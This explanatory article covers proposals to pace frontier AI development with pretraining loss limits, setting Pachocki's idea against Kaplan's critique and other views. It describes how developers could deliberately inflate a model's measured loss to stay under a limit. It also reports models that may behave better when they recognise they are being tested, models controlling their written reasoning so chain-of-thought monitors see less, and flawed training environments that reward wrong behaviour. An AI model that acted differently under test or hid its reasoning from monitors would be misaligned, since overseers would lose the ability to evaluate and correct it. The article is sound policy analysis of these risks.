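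*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, so developers should compare their progress by loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At the recent pace, OpenAI's unreleased model is about two and a half months of progress away from 0.70.

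Pachocki therefore wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One example is developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers would then set the next limit.

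Loss is a practical measure because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and does not max out as ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping is cheaper. But Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance, and colleagues at OpenAI soon stressed that his idea was not yet a specific proposal.

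### Why training compute is a poor substitute

As mentioned earlier, Kaplan also disclosed in the article that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. Many took considerably less. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

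Efficiency gains can explain this without any intent to avoid a rule, because every developer wants to free up chips for experiments and serving customers. A company trying to avoid the threshold would also tend to stop just below it, as the French employers did, rather than far below it. Anthropic had been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

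The disclosure covers "most" models, so the strongest may still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, guesses Mythos and Fable do. But Kaplan predicts a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single model. If so, a threshold at that level would miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

The news also weakens plans for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, hidden cluster may be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute it takes to develop the dangerous abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers loss a better basis for limits than compute because loss also reflects gains in efficiency.

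### What loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

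| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so the two sets of losses are not comparable. Within each company, though, capability rose by 10 to 22 points while loss hardly moved. A loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

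Pachocki had already acknowledged in his article that loss does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and he mentioned "other measurements" in his proposal. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not quite propose such a limit.

### How a developer could shift the number

A developer could also make its loss look worse without making its products worse. It could change how quickly the model's learning slows at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or train the model to refine whole passages instead of predicting the next token. Customers do not choose a model for its low loss, so the company loses almost nothing if the figure is worse. Lowering a model's score on general tests is harder, because the company must either weaken the product or lie about it.

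*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign a probability of zero to some correct tokens. A subtler version would be enough to comply with a limit. For example, a model with a loss of 0.70 could learn to give a probability of one in a million to a symbol that makes up 1% of the test. Each occurrence would add 13.8 to the total, raising the average to about 0.83 and making the model look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

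Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice flagrant cases by reading the training code and data. They could also retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Auditors would have more trouble with a company that had an ordinary technical reason for changing its training objective.

Even honest developers can get different losses for equally good predictions, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 120 for each of two models. If one model splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a comparison that ignored this would put its models closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party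 could easily provide a shared test.

### A push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that if companies may not improve pretraining beyond a certain point, they will put more effort into the later stage of training, which the limit does not cover. They could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and apply very intensive reinforcement learning, or even move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage.

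Measurements provide good evidence that developers can make such a switch. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to later training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time leading companies turned to reinforcement learning.

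But these gains happened without any limit on pretraining. They show that reinforcement learning can partly replace better pretraining, but they don't show that a limit would make companies rely on it more. That prediction is still plausible, because companies under competitive pressure would be unlikely to leave their chips idle. How much they would shift to reinforcement learning is harder to predict. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If further gains instead need better pretraining, a limit would redirect less work and slow progress more.

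Kaplan's claim that the shift would be dangerous is also mostly a prediction. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for its behaviour. If one rewards the wrong behaviour, more intensive training can make the model better at that behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

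Kaplan also gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four models that went through later training at about the same time. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the comparison preliminary, partly because Fable was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the strength of pretraining rather than the amount of reinforcement learning. A more direct test would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and compare their behaviour.

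Pachocki worries instead that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes monitors that read it less useful. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He replies that AI monitors can improve along with the models they watch. That is another prediction, and better monitors would not help much if the model writes nothing down. The two scientists largely agree on the measurements but disagree about whether better pretraining or heavier reinforcement learning would be harder to control.

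### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a score for general ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far people remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Developers would have less room to shift their effort to methods the limit doesn't count, because gains from reinforcement learning would count too.

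Measuring ability after all training means a company learns whether it has crossed the limit only after paying for the training. Evaluators also need access to the company's most closely guarded models, though Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give some evaluators access. A model that recognises a test can also behave differently during it, and this doesn't affect a measurement of loss in the same way.

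Kaplan's measures could also support Dario Amodei's idea that a company wait some number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. For example, with invented numbers, if the wait is 30 days and the model would make research 20% faster, the company gives up about six days' worth of research at its old pace. If the model would double the pace, the company gives up 30 days' worth. The company therefore gives up the most research when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when safety researchers most need the time. In late November, Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, a much larger burden than filing a report.

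Kaplan's preference for a capability score does not obviously favour Anthropic. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so a limit on that score might restrict Anthropic first. However, Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public settings, and it had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

### Unused progress and the difficulty of agreeing

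A limit on finished models would not stop companies from discovering better training methods. If a company found ways to make pretraining four times as efficient while a limit was in force, it could use all of them as soon as the limit ended. A spy or a rival could also steal them. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused methods an overhang and would also restrict research on training methods. They still support a limit on loss because it would provide time and companies could improve the rule later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers limits on capability a fundamentally bad way to slow AI and prefers caps on compute or delays in using new models.

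Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give pretraining loss no more attention than two other measures: how much of the work of building models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Those measures are closer to what Pachocki and Kaplan both fear, but harder to express as one number that every company calculates the same way.

Both men had signed a joint statement from AI developers calling for the ability to slow down if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. According to the statement, every company faces pressure not to slow down alone. A common limit would ease that pressure, but Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent companies from coordinating a pause. Kaplan describes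 Pachocki's limits as ones each laboratory could adopt on its own. Individual limits may be easier to defend in court, but a company that keeps its promise could fall behind rivals that break theirs or never make one.
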